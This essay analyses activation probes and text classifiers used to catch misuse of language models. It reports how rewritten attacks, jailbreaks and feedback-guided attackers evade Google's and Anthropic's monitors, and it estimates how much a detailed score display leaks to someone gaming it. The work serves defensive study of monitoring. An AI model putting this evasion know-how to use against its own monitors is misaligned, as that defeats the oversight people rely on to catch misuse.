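### How editing a prompt differs from training a model

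Much of the evidence on Goodhart's law comes from training, and only part of it applies to writing prompts. Training changes the model's parameters, and therefore the activations that any given text produces. A trait direction found before training may not mean the same thing afterwards, because the model could come to represent flattery differently. Editing a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, along with whatever relationship holds between the model's activations and its behaviour, so the author can only choose which of the model's possible states to put it in.

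A cap on the number of edits to a prompt still leaves an enormous number of possible states. Picking the best of 20 replies to one fixed prompt can make any particular reply at most 20 times as likely, which limits how far a bad scorer can promote a truly rare reply. Rewriting the prompt has no comparable limit. One added sentence can turn a reply that the model would practically never have given into the one it gives every time, while a long addition may do almost nothing. For this reason, Wahi warns against treating a cap on the number of edits as a cap on the change in behaviour.

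Prompts have a practical advantage over training because anyone can compare two versions line by line and restore the old one in a minute, whereas the effects of a bad training run are spread across billions of model weights. But a system prompt applies to every conversation that follows, so if the support chatbot's author settles on a version that only looks honest, all her users get it.

The amount of pressure also differs. Training may adjust a model many thousands of times against the same score, while the volunteers in the MIT study wrote fewer than two prompts each. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares how well training and several methods that do not change the model's parameters, including repeated prompting and an evolutionary search over prompts, find loopholes in regulations. Given the same number of attempts, training found more, according to Wahi,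 although he cautions against treating the size of the advantage in one example as a general rule.

So a hobbyist who compares two drafts risks little more than a reading that is slightly too favourable. The risk grows with the number of versions tried. It grows fastest with an automated optimizer, which can test a thousand drafts and will keep the one rewording in fifty that improves only the reading as readily as one that also improves the behaviour.

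## How well do activation monitors work against people who try to avoid them?

Most people who write prompts don't want to fool a monitor, but someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack does. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use activation probes to catch such people, and in January 2026 both published detailed tests of how well the probes detect them.

### Google's probe for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on only 3,175 prompts. Of these, 1,928 were short requests for help with an attack, 1,206 were harmless, and 41 were conversations that turned malicious over several turns. The team deliberately chose test prompts that differed from the training set. Some were nearly a million tokens long, and some were innocent questions about security, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The team also collected published jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get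 round a model's safety training.

In the hardest test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests to make them less recognisable. Rewriting can remove the harm from a request, so an attack counted only if a judge model found the reply at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training had written for the original request.

The table compares the team's selected probe, which uses the rolling window and a threshold chosen to limit false alarms, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to read and classify each prompt.

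| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Innocent security questions wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

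The probe and Flash, a language model, did equally well on plain requests, but rewritten requests got past the probe about twice as often as they got past Flash. The test included 431 rewritten attacks, so chance could move either rate by up to about five percentage points, which is far too little to explain the difference. A company that tested only on published jailbreaks would have reached the opposite conclusion, that its probe was more robust than Flash.

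The 42.46 per cent miss rate depends partly on where the team set the threshold. An earlier version of their rule for setting it gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight. Under that rule, the same design wrongly flagged only 0.21 per cent of ordinary short prompts but missed 69.61 per cent of the rewritten attacks. A much stricter probe missed only 3.94 per cent of them but flagged 43.97 per cent of harmless long prompts, which would make it useless in a product. A variant of the selected probe that combined the token scores differently missed 22.97 per cent, close to Flash's rate, but the team did not focus on it because its performance varied more between training runs.

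### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

In a cascade, a probe settles the clear cases and leaves the doubtful ones to a language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained to recognise conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences. When false alarms were allowed on 1 per cent of the other conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 per cent. Neither is good enough to block users on its own, but a probe used as a first filter can have a much lower threshold, because a false alarm only means that the language model checks the conversation too.

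Kramár and colleagues' cascade lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and leaves the rest to a language model. The best version used Flash as that model and consulted it on a small share of prompts (the paper gives both 8 per cent and about 3 per cent). Its overall error was lower than Flash's alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

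A cascade is less effective against attackers who adapt. If a rewritten attack scores below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends it to Flash, even if Flash would have recognised it immediately. The overall error also weights false alarms so heavily that a cascade can lower it without catching any more disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little against adaptive attacks. They cite work by Milad Nasr and colleagues to argue that stopping such attacks is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

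### Does feedback help an attacker?

Google's original method for producing rewritten attacks was more elaborate. An attacking model had ten turns at each request. After each turn, it received feedback on whether the attempt had got past the monitor and whether the target model had given a harmful reply, and it could use the whole history to write the next attempt. The team tested 100 requests, with 20 separate runs for each.

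Anyone who tries ten times has more chances than someone who tries once, so the team compared the ten turns with ten fresh first attempts made without any feedback. If M of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, the chance that at least one of T independent first attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − M/20)ᵀ

If 4 of the 20 first attempts at a request worked, ten independent attempts, each starting afresh, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Across all 100 requests, independent attempts would have succeeded on more requests than the attacking model did using feedback, for any number of turns above one.

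This result is surprising because the calculation, if anything, understates how well independent attempts work. An attack that works one time in 50 will usually show no successes in 20 runs, and the formula then gives it a zero chance of success. The team also tried showing the attacking model a few successes and failures from other runs. Feedback then did better than independent attempts, but only by a negligible margin. They therefore used a single rewrite for their main results, reporting that the iterative method was not significantly better. Repeated attempts still help, as the 89 per cent shows, but in this experiment the benefit came from the number of attempts rather than from what the attacker learned between them.

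A live score might help an attacker more than this feedback did, because the attacking model never saw the probe's score. With a threshold of 0.5, attempts scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both come back as "caught", but a live score would show that the first had nearly succeeded. The attacking model also had only ten turns, which is a short search. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, success on the first attempt rose from 20 to 26 per cent. AlphaEvolve worked from a measured success rate, which is graded like a live score but summarises many attempts instead of one.

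Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, found a much larger effect from only slightly richer feedback. They built a probe using McKenzie and colleagues' method and asked several language models to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss. After each batch, they told the models which examples had worked, with brief reasons. The probe missed 8.0 per cent of GPT-5's examples in the first batch and 63.6 per cent in the second half of the batches. The miss rate rose from 12 to 42 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, while GPT-OSS-120B did not improve. The first-batch figures are all multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests about 25 examples each, but the rise for GPT-5 is much too large to be luck.

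The attackers in the two experiments had different tasks. Google's attacker had to get help with one particular cyberattack, and the attempt failed if the reply was harmless. GPT-5 could write any conversation that a judge considered high-stakes, so it could focus on the subjects the probe handled worst. That freedom probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5's success. When Blandfort and Graham restricted GPT-5 to one field at a time, such as medicine or mental health, a probe on a smaller model still missed between 40 and 89 per cent of GPT-5's examples, though each figure comes from a single run. The judge was also fallible, and rated a problem with updating a mailing address as high-stakes.

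The support chatbot's author falls between these two attackers. She has a fixed purpose, but she doesn't need any particular reply and can word the prompt in many ways.

### Anthropic's probe in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from every layer, and its second stage is a language model trained for the purpose. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the language model at 45 per cent. Google's probe scores only what the user has sent, but Anthropic's keeps scoring while the model writes its reply, so a request that looked harmless can still raise the score once the model begins to answer.

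In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent 5.5 per cent of exchanges for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges for refusal. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1 per cent. The first version of its classifiers, which did not use a probe, added 23.7 per cent to computation and refused another 0.38 per cent of harmless queries.

Anthropic also paid outsiders up to $35,000 to break the system by getting it to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the version with the probe and found one such attack, after 30 hours of work.

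| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The version with the probe has the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure in 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate of the cascade without a probe, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, and one or none nearly half the time. At the oldest system's rate, the chance of one or none is about 12 per cent. These figures treat attempts as independent, which they are not, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The tests are good evidence that adding a probe let the system run on much less compute without obviously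 weakening it, but weaker evidence that the probe made it harder to break.

Some attackers are stronger than the bounty hunters. No bounty hunter found an approach that worked against the cascade of two language models on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic nevertheless says that its probes are "harder to fool" than a check on the model's output, because a model's internal state is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final text. An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring*, from a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reported that activation monitors withstood attacks better than text classifiers "across all levels of access".

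Later results are mixed. Flash, which reads text, did better than activation probes on Google's rewritten attacks. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on four families of known attack, none tailored to a particular monitor, with every monitor set to a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The activation probe missed fewer harmful replies than both text classifiers on two families, came between them on a third, and did slightly worse than both on the fourth. It still missed between 33 and 86 per cent of harmful replies across the four families.

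*Activation Monitoring*, McKenzie and colleagues, and Cunningham and colleagues all report that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. This supports combining the two, as Google and Anthropic have done, whichever is harder to fool.

### What the tests let attackers see

*SoK* (2026), an evaluation of defences against jailbreaks, distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read the replies, from white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and can inspect everything inside it. Someone watching a live display fits neither description, because he can't inspect the model but sees a number derived from its internals after every edit to his prompt.

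Anthropic's bounty hunters had black-box access, so they could see when the system refused them but not its scores. The low failure rate therefore applies to a system that hides its scores. At the other extreme, Bailey and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that an attacker with full access to a model can shape its activations so that probes miss harmful behaviour.

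An attacker may also have a copy of the monitor without access to the provider's system. Some widely used text classifiers are free to download, so if a provider relies on one, anybody can practise against it in private. Aremu and colleagues found that attacks tuned on such a copy evaded every standard monitor they tested, including an activation probe, at least 79 per cent of the time. Their own monitor, which depends on a secret key, more than halved that rate. They also define an attacker who can query the provider's actual monitor and use its answers, but they did not test one. A live display that shared the monitor's signal would put an attacker in that position.

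*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) evaluates a jailbreak detector separately against an attacker who can query only its score and against one who has the weights. A provider could run the same comparison on its own probe before deciding whether to show anyone the scores.

Some of the case for probes assumes that outsiders will not see their output. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report a probe that caught 98.5 per cent of the harmful prompts in one collection, after they excluded those designed as jailbreaks. They argue that probes give the defender an advantage because an attacker who can only send prompts cannot access the signal. A live display of the same probe's output would give that attacker part of the signal.

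## How much more does a detailed display reveal than a coarse one?

A provider can choose how much detail to show a prompt author. It can tell her only whether her prompt passes, put the prompt into one of three bands, or give a percentage, as the MIT display does. It can also score each word to show which ones raise the sycophancy reading, or publish the trait direction so that she can compute the readings herself.

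### Counting the bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A display that can show k results conveys at most log₂ k bits per submitted prompt, so a verdict conveys at most one bit and a percentage with 101 levels conveys at most 6.66. The table gives the totals for an author who submits 200 drafts. The total for per-word scores is based on 100-word prompts, and the total for a direction is based on 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each.

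| Disclosure | Most bits per submission | Most bits over 200 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict | 1 | 200 |
| Three bands | 1.58 | 317 |
| Percentage | 6.66 | 1,332 |
| Percentage for every word | 666 | about 133,000 |
| The direction itself | no submission needed | about 65,500, once |

These figures are upper limits, and real displays usually convey less. A verdict carries a full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely. If one prompt in 20 fails, the average verdict carries about 0.29 bits. Someone who changes two words at a time can roughly guess the next percentage, so she learns less than 6.66 bits from seeing it.

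The first row rarely describes a working monitor, because anyone the monitor blocks learns its verdict. Most providers are therefore choosing between showing only the verdict and showing something more detailed.

The direction takes fewer bits than 200 rounds of scores per word, but it reveals more. With an open-weights model, anyone who has the direction can calculate the reading for any prompt in private, as often as they like. The direction alone is of little use with a closed model, because outsiders can't see the activations. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) shows that if a model is just a weighted sum of its inputs, one explanation of how strongly each input affects the output reveals every weight. Scores per word wouldn't expose the direction that easily, because a trait score is a weighted sum of activations, not of words, but they would still show the author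 which parts of her prompt to work on.

In experiments on seven language models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that revealing a model's reasoning, or the numbers behind its choice of words, leaked about half a bit more per query and reduced the median number of attempts a jailbreak needed from thousands to tens. The number of attempts was inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query, so ordinary replies must have leaked a few hundredths of a bit or less.

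### Overfitting to a hidden test

Suppose the provider tries to make its display more reliable by testing each draft of the system prompt on 10,000 hidden messages. The software runs the chatbot on every message and averages the probe readings, which range from 0 to 1. If the support chatbot's author submits one draft, the result is a good estimate of the average reading in real use. If she submits 200 drafts and uses each result to write the next, her prompt may become tailored to those 10,000 messages in particular.

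Adaptive data analysis is the study of this kind of overfitting, in which earlier results from a dataset influence what somebody tries on it next. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the field. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how to calculate a limit on overfitting from a number of bits.

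It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Take one draft, written without any feedback from the test, and n independent test messages. The chance that the test average differs from the true average by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

Now suppose the author has received t bits of feedback. She can have seen at most 2ᵗ different sequences of results. If she responds to the same results in the same way every time, she can end up with at most 2ᵗ different drafts. The chance that the test is off by more than ε for any of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is

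2ᵗ × 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the provider will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √((t ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With 10,000 test messages and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.01 for an author who gets no feedback. After 200 submissions, it is 0.08 if the display shows a verdict, 0.11 if it shows one of three bands, and 0.22 if it shows a percentage. If an author's final draft averages 0.30 on the test, its true average could be as high as 0.38 after 200 verdicts, or 0.52 after 200 percentages. The provider would need about 65,000 test messages to give the percentage display the same bound as the verdict.

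The bound covers the worst case, including a prompt writer who uses every result as cleverly as possible. Ordinary people seem to do much less damage. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred machine-learning contests on Kaggle, which found little sign of severe overfitting even though contestants could see their scores.

A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only overfitting to the test messages, not a fixed probe's blind spots. A rewording that evades the probe lowers the average both on the hidden test and in real use, so more test messages wouldn't help. A coarser display might make such a rewording harder to find, but the formula doesn't measure by how much. Because the MIT display reads the prompt directly, it has no hidden test messages, and only the count of bits applies to it.

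Dwork and colleagues also show that unsurprising answers reveal very little. In their "reusable holdout", an analyst works on her own data and checks her results against a hidden set. The software only confirms the match when the two agree, and returns a number, with random noise added, only when they disagree. Likewise, if at most five of an author's 200 verdicts are failures, there are about 2.6 billion possible sequences, or 31 bits instead of 200. The bound then drops from 0.08 to 0.04.

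### Reporting only clear improvements

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied this idea to public rankings in machine-learning contests. Their mechanism stores the best score so far. If a new entry beats it by more than a fixed step, the mechanism publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. The table shows what the support chatbot's author would see with a step of 0.05. Lower scores are better.

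| Draft | Average on the hidden test | What the author sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

A score between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.05 only about 20 times, however many drafts she submits. A complete record of what she saw therefore needs to list only the drafts at which the number changed and the new values. With a step of η and m drafts, Blum and Hardt put the length of this record at no more than

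(1/η + 2) × log₂(4m/η)

bits. For 200 drafts and a step of 0.05 this comes to 307 bits, about the same as three bands, so the Ladder does little for a patient hobbyist. Its advantage appears when a program submits 100,000 drafts. The Ladder then reveals at most about 505 bits, while a verdict could reveal 100,000 and a percentage more than 665,000. With 10,000 test messages, the bound is 0.13 for the Ladder, plus up to 0.05 for the step. For the other two it is greater than 1, which is no limit at all on a number between 0 and 1.

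The Ladder also worked on real data. Blum and Hardt used it to rerun a Kaggle contest with 1,785 entries from 200 teams, and the new ranking differed from the original by only a few swaps among the top ten, none statistically significant. In a simulated attack, Kaggle's five-decimal scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's were only slightly off.

A coarse display would be frustrating to learn from, though. Draft 2 was slightly better than the draft before it and draft 4 was worse, but the number the author saw didn't change either time. A coarse display also doesn't deal with blind spots, which can lower a reading by much more than one step.

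The protection also weakens if one person opens many accounts, because each account gets its own record of feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Showing several traits at once causes a similar problem. Few drafts set a new record on a single score, but when six scores are shown, a draft that is mediocre overall may still be the best so far for someone who cares mainly about toxicity and a little about empathy. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it would without any feedback. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of that logarithm, the data needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but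 multiplies the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four public benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten tasks. In one version, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's scores on all the tasks, but only if no earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The second version did more harm. In 95 per cent of its trials, the attacker's entry came first on the reused test data but not on fresh data, compared with about half when only the overall score was visible. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. The six percentages on the 2026 MIT display come to about 40 bits per submission. If they were averages over 10,000 test messages, the bound after 200 submissions would be 0.53.

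### What people do about a threshold

These calculations allow for an author who learns as much as she can from each result, but most people want to pass with as little effort as possible. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could admit children based on the number of books in their homes, but once parents heard about it, they could buy books that nobody would read.

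Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for sorting people into those who pass and those who fail. Contestant may then change the inputs to the rule, but every change carries a penalty. Passing is worth 1 and failing −1, so moving from failing to passing gains 2, and Contestant makes a change only if the penalty is less than that.

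Suppose a firm scores chatbots for honesty from 0 to 10 and wants to launch only those that deserve at least 5. Raising a score by one point without making the chatbot more honest takes its author one unit of effort, and passing is worth two units to the author. If the firm publishes a threshold of 5, an author whose chatbot deserves a 4 will spend one unit to pass, and every other chatbot that deserves more than 3 will pass too. The firm does better to publish a threshold of 7. Chatbots that deserve more than 5 will still pass, because their authors need less than two units of effort to reach 7, but authors whose chatbots deserve 5 or less won't find it worthwhile. The only chatbots wrongly rejected are those that deserve exactly 5.

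But the burden falls on honest authors. A chatbot that deserves a 6 was already good enough, yet its author now has to spend 1 on raising its score. If the deserving chatbots are spread evenly between 5 and 10, two in five of their authors have to do this, so the average spent across all of them is 0.4.

The firm also has to know how difficult gaming is. If an optimizer reduces the difficulty from 1 to 0.1 per point, raising a score by up to 20 points is worthwhile. The scale has only ten points, so no threshold will keep anyone out. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates of difficulty were partly wrong. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to his malware would defeat the purpose of sending it. Rewording a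 system prompt is also easy, so a score that responds to wording alone has no such protection.

### Gaming and real improvement

In the honesty example, an author can change her score but not her chatbot, so every response to the threshold counts as gaming. In practice, she might respond by making the chatbot more honest, which is what the firm wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule will lead people to make real improvements instead of gaming the score.

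Their example is a student who gets marks for a test and for homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework. An hour of studying adds only 2 points to each. If the teacher grades the test alone, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the grade is the sum of both marks, an hour of studying adds 4 points and an hour of either kind of dishonesty adds only 3. The student therefore studies, as the teacher wants, even though studying is the slower way to improve either mark.

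This works because the student would need more time to earn the same marks without studying. Matching an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, he could match it with 20 minutes of each, which is less than an hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no reasonable way of combining the marks would then persuade him to study.

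A prompt author's position is closer to the second case, because rewording is much quicker than improving the chatbot. Suppose rewording raises a score 20 times as fast as honest work. The firm would then need at least 20 scores, each requiring its own trick, before honest work became the better choice. Adding scores won't help if one trick raises them all, and scores taken from the same activations may well share weaknesses.

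Under Allouah and Duchi's result, more scores make honest work more attractive, but they also reveal more if the prompt's author can see them all. The student's incentive comes from the final grade, so the teacher example suggests that a provider could measure many things and report only one combined result.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally distinguishes gaming, which changes only what a rule predicts, from improvement, which also makes the outcome better. It gives the hypothetical example of a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If writing such code makes people better programmers, the company's rule encourages improvement. If good programmers merely happen to write more of it, applicants will produce more code without getting better at the job, though the company's records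 would look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that reward improvement requires working out what causes what. A correlation between readings and honesty, however strong, is therefore not enough to design such rules.

They also show that a rule that looks only at a symptom can encourage improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. A sycophancy reading is such a symptom, so showing it to prompt writers could still do some good if the easiest way to lower it were to make the chatbot more honest.

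### Hiding the rule

Firms often justify secret credit scores by citing the risk of gaming. Hardt and colleagues answer that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that a secret rule can also make more mistakes than an open one. They define the "price of opacity" as the rule's error rate when people respond to their best guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule exactly.

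If the firm in the earlier example keeps its threshold of 7 secret, authors might conclude from their friends' results that it is 6.8. An author whose chatbot deserves a 6 would then raise its score to 6.8 and fail. The same would happen to every other chatbot that deserves between 5 and 6.8, and those already between 6.8 and 7 would fail because their authors would see no need to raise their scores. The firm would turn away 40 per cent of the chatbots it wanted because the authors' guess was 0.2 too low. If they guessed 7.2 instead, it would lose only the 4 per cent between 5 and 5.2.

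Ghalme and colleagues tested a hidden rule on about 20,000 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, using simulated applicants who learned the rule from examples. The error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than with an open rule when applicants had few examples, and still about 4 points higher when each had 4,096. The harm fell mostly on creditworthy people with few contacts to learn from.

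The result depends on how the owner chose its rule. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, the owner sets a demanding threshold because it expects people to know the rule and game it, and then hides the rule anyway. An owner that could predict people's guesses could allow for them. Hiding the rule can also reduce mistakes, when wrong guesses happen to cancel out the rule's own errors. It is certain to increase mistakes only if the share of people whose result depends on knowing the rule is more than twice the error rate under an open rule. In the example, every extra mistake is the rejection of a good chatbot, which a provider that cares mainly about missed attacks might accept.

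*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) also argues against secrecy, but assumes instead that people respond to rules from earlier rounds, as applicants do when a university publishes last year's cut-off scores. In that setting, hiding the current rule may not benefit its owner and can greatly increase the number of mistakes the owner makes.

Economists have found conditions under which vagueness does help. The idea dates back at least to 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't tell what the examination would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker who has two tasks and finds one easier. His employer doesn't know which, and she wants him to put effort into both. If he knows how the pay scheme works,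 he can concentrate on the easier task, so she tells him that a coin toss will decide which task pays more.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of a worker's two tasks will pay 3 per unit of work and which will pay 1. If he does ten units of one task, he earns either 30 or 10. If he does five of each, he earns 20 however the coin falls. The average is 20 in both cases, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to divide his effort. The employer has to pay him higher wages for any risk that remains.

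Ederer and colleagues show that a suitable open scheme is better for the employer than a secret one if she knows which task the worker prefers, if he isn't risk-averse enough to work on both, or if balanced effort matters too little to her. They consider only pay that rises linearly with measured performance. If she could use contracts of any complexity, an open one could achieve the same result for less money. Their secret scheme also hides little from the worker, who knows both rates of pay and the odds.

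A developer with a launch date might fit this model, because she knows her prompt's weak points better than the provider does and has a lot to lose by failing. Someone trying to evade a monitor fits it badly if he loses nothing by failing. An optimizer also fits it badly, because it can try again.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies how vague the owner of a decision rule should be about it. The owner announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, a company might tell applicants that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. People then prepare for the worst case. Accuracy is generally highest somewhere between full disclosure and none, and it can be higher than if nobody had responded to the rule.

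Hiding only the threshold achieves much less. Suppose the firm announces that its threshold for honesty lies somewhere between 5 and 7, when it is really 5. Cautious authors aim for 7, so those whose chatbots deserve more than 5 do the work to get there and the rest give up. The same chatbots pass, and their authors do the same work, as if the firm had announced a threshold of 7. Hiding the threshold also works only if every author is cautious. An author whose chatbot deserves a 4.5 can guess that the threshold is 5, raise the score by half a point and pass.

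## Does keeping the signal secret protect it?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. The people using the cipher could change the key whenever they liked. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle as "The enemy knows the system being used".

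Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this history to AI. They concede that hiding a design makes an attack harder, because the attacker first has to work out what they are attacking, but they object to secrecy as the main protection. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and a developer who relies on nobody finding it has a false sense of security.

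A provider that followed Kerckhoffs's principle would assume attackers know that it uses a probe, which layer the probe reads and how the training worked. It would then need a small piece of information to keep secret as the key.

### What could the key be?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, says that a secret that a defence relies on must be easy for the defender to replace, and that people who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Four things about a probe-based monitor could be kept secret.

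| Candidate | Can the provider replace it? | Can outsiders get at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Yes, with some work | They can write similar ones |
| Trait direction | Yes, by retraining | They can compute a similar one if the weights are open |
| Threshold | Yes, at once | A handful of verdicts gives it away |
| Held-out probe, replaced regularly | Yes, cheaply | Only through its verdicts |

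Google trained its cyberattack probes on 3,175 prompts, but an outsider could probably train a similar probe on other examples, because requests for help with an attack resemble one another whoever writes them. Keeping the training examples secret may offer more protection for deception probes, since Natarajan and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the pair of instructions used in training.

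A sycophancy direction has to point to wherever the model represents sycophancy, so anyone looking for the same trait in the same model is likely to find a similar direction. Its 4,096 numbers therefore don't protect it the way 128 or 256 random bits protect a modern cipher key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), which proposed an image classifier with a secret key, required the keyed part to be independent of the data so that nobody could learn it from the training set. A trait direction doesn't meet that requirement, because it comes entirely from data. The paper also assumed that an attacker who saw the output of the keyed part could easily discover the key. A live display shows that kind of output, but only as one number per trait, and users of a closed model can't see the activations that produced it.

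The threshold is a single number, and on a scale with 101 steps it contains at most 6.66 bits of information, so seven well-chosen verdicts could be enough to find it. The provider can change the threshold quickly but can't move it far without making either false positives or false negatives too common.

A held-out probe that the provider regularly replaces comes closest to a real key. Nobody outside the provider sees its scores, and each replacement makes any information leaked through its verdicts less useful. Probes also take little compute to train. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes an earlier defence for image classifiers whose secret can be changed only by retraining the whole model.

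How much replacing a probe helps depends on whether the new one has different blind spots. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes image classifiers with different keys built in to make the copies differ. An attack made for one copy no longer works on a copy with another key, but someone who can watch a copy's inputs and outputs can still build attacks against it. A probe retrained on the same examples at the same layer would be nearly identical to the old one and make nearly the same mistakes. The provider would have to vary the examples, the layer or the type of probe, and every version would still have to detect the harm well, which limits how different they can be. Aremu and colleagues' results with their keyed monitor suggest that a key can help a good deal without stopping every attack.

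### Why openness helps software more than language models

Kerckhoffs asked only that a system stay secure if its design is published. Supporters of open-source software often go further and argue that publication makes a program safer, because more people will look for its bugs. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on whether this holds for language models and concluded that at present it mostly doesn't. They note that even for software the evidence is mixed, and cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of vulnerabilities.

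They argue in part that models are hard to repair. A security fix for a program usually changes a few lines and arrives by automatic update. Cheap ways of retraining a language model often fail to remove a vulnerability and sometimes only hide it better, while retraining from scratch costs too much to repeat after every discovery. People also can't read a model's weights the way they read code, so extra reviewers find fewer vulnerabilities, and finding any takes more expertise.

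The victims are different too. A security update protects the person who installs it, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack on other people has no reason to install one. Nobody can take the model back if he has downloaded it, and updates installed by honest users don't protect his victims.

Zingg and colleagues are more tentative about guardrails, the filters and monitors around a model. They cite three papers that give "some evidence" that access to guardrails can make attacks more successful, but they report no figures. They think openness currently favours attackers, mainly because developers can't easily fix the weaknesses they learn about. They also acknowledge that much of what researchers know about attacks on closed models came from studying open ones.

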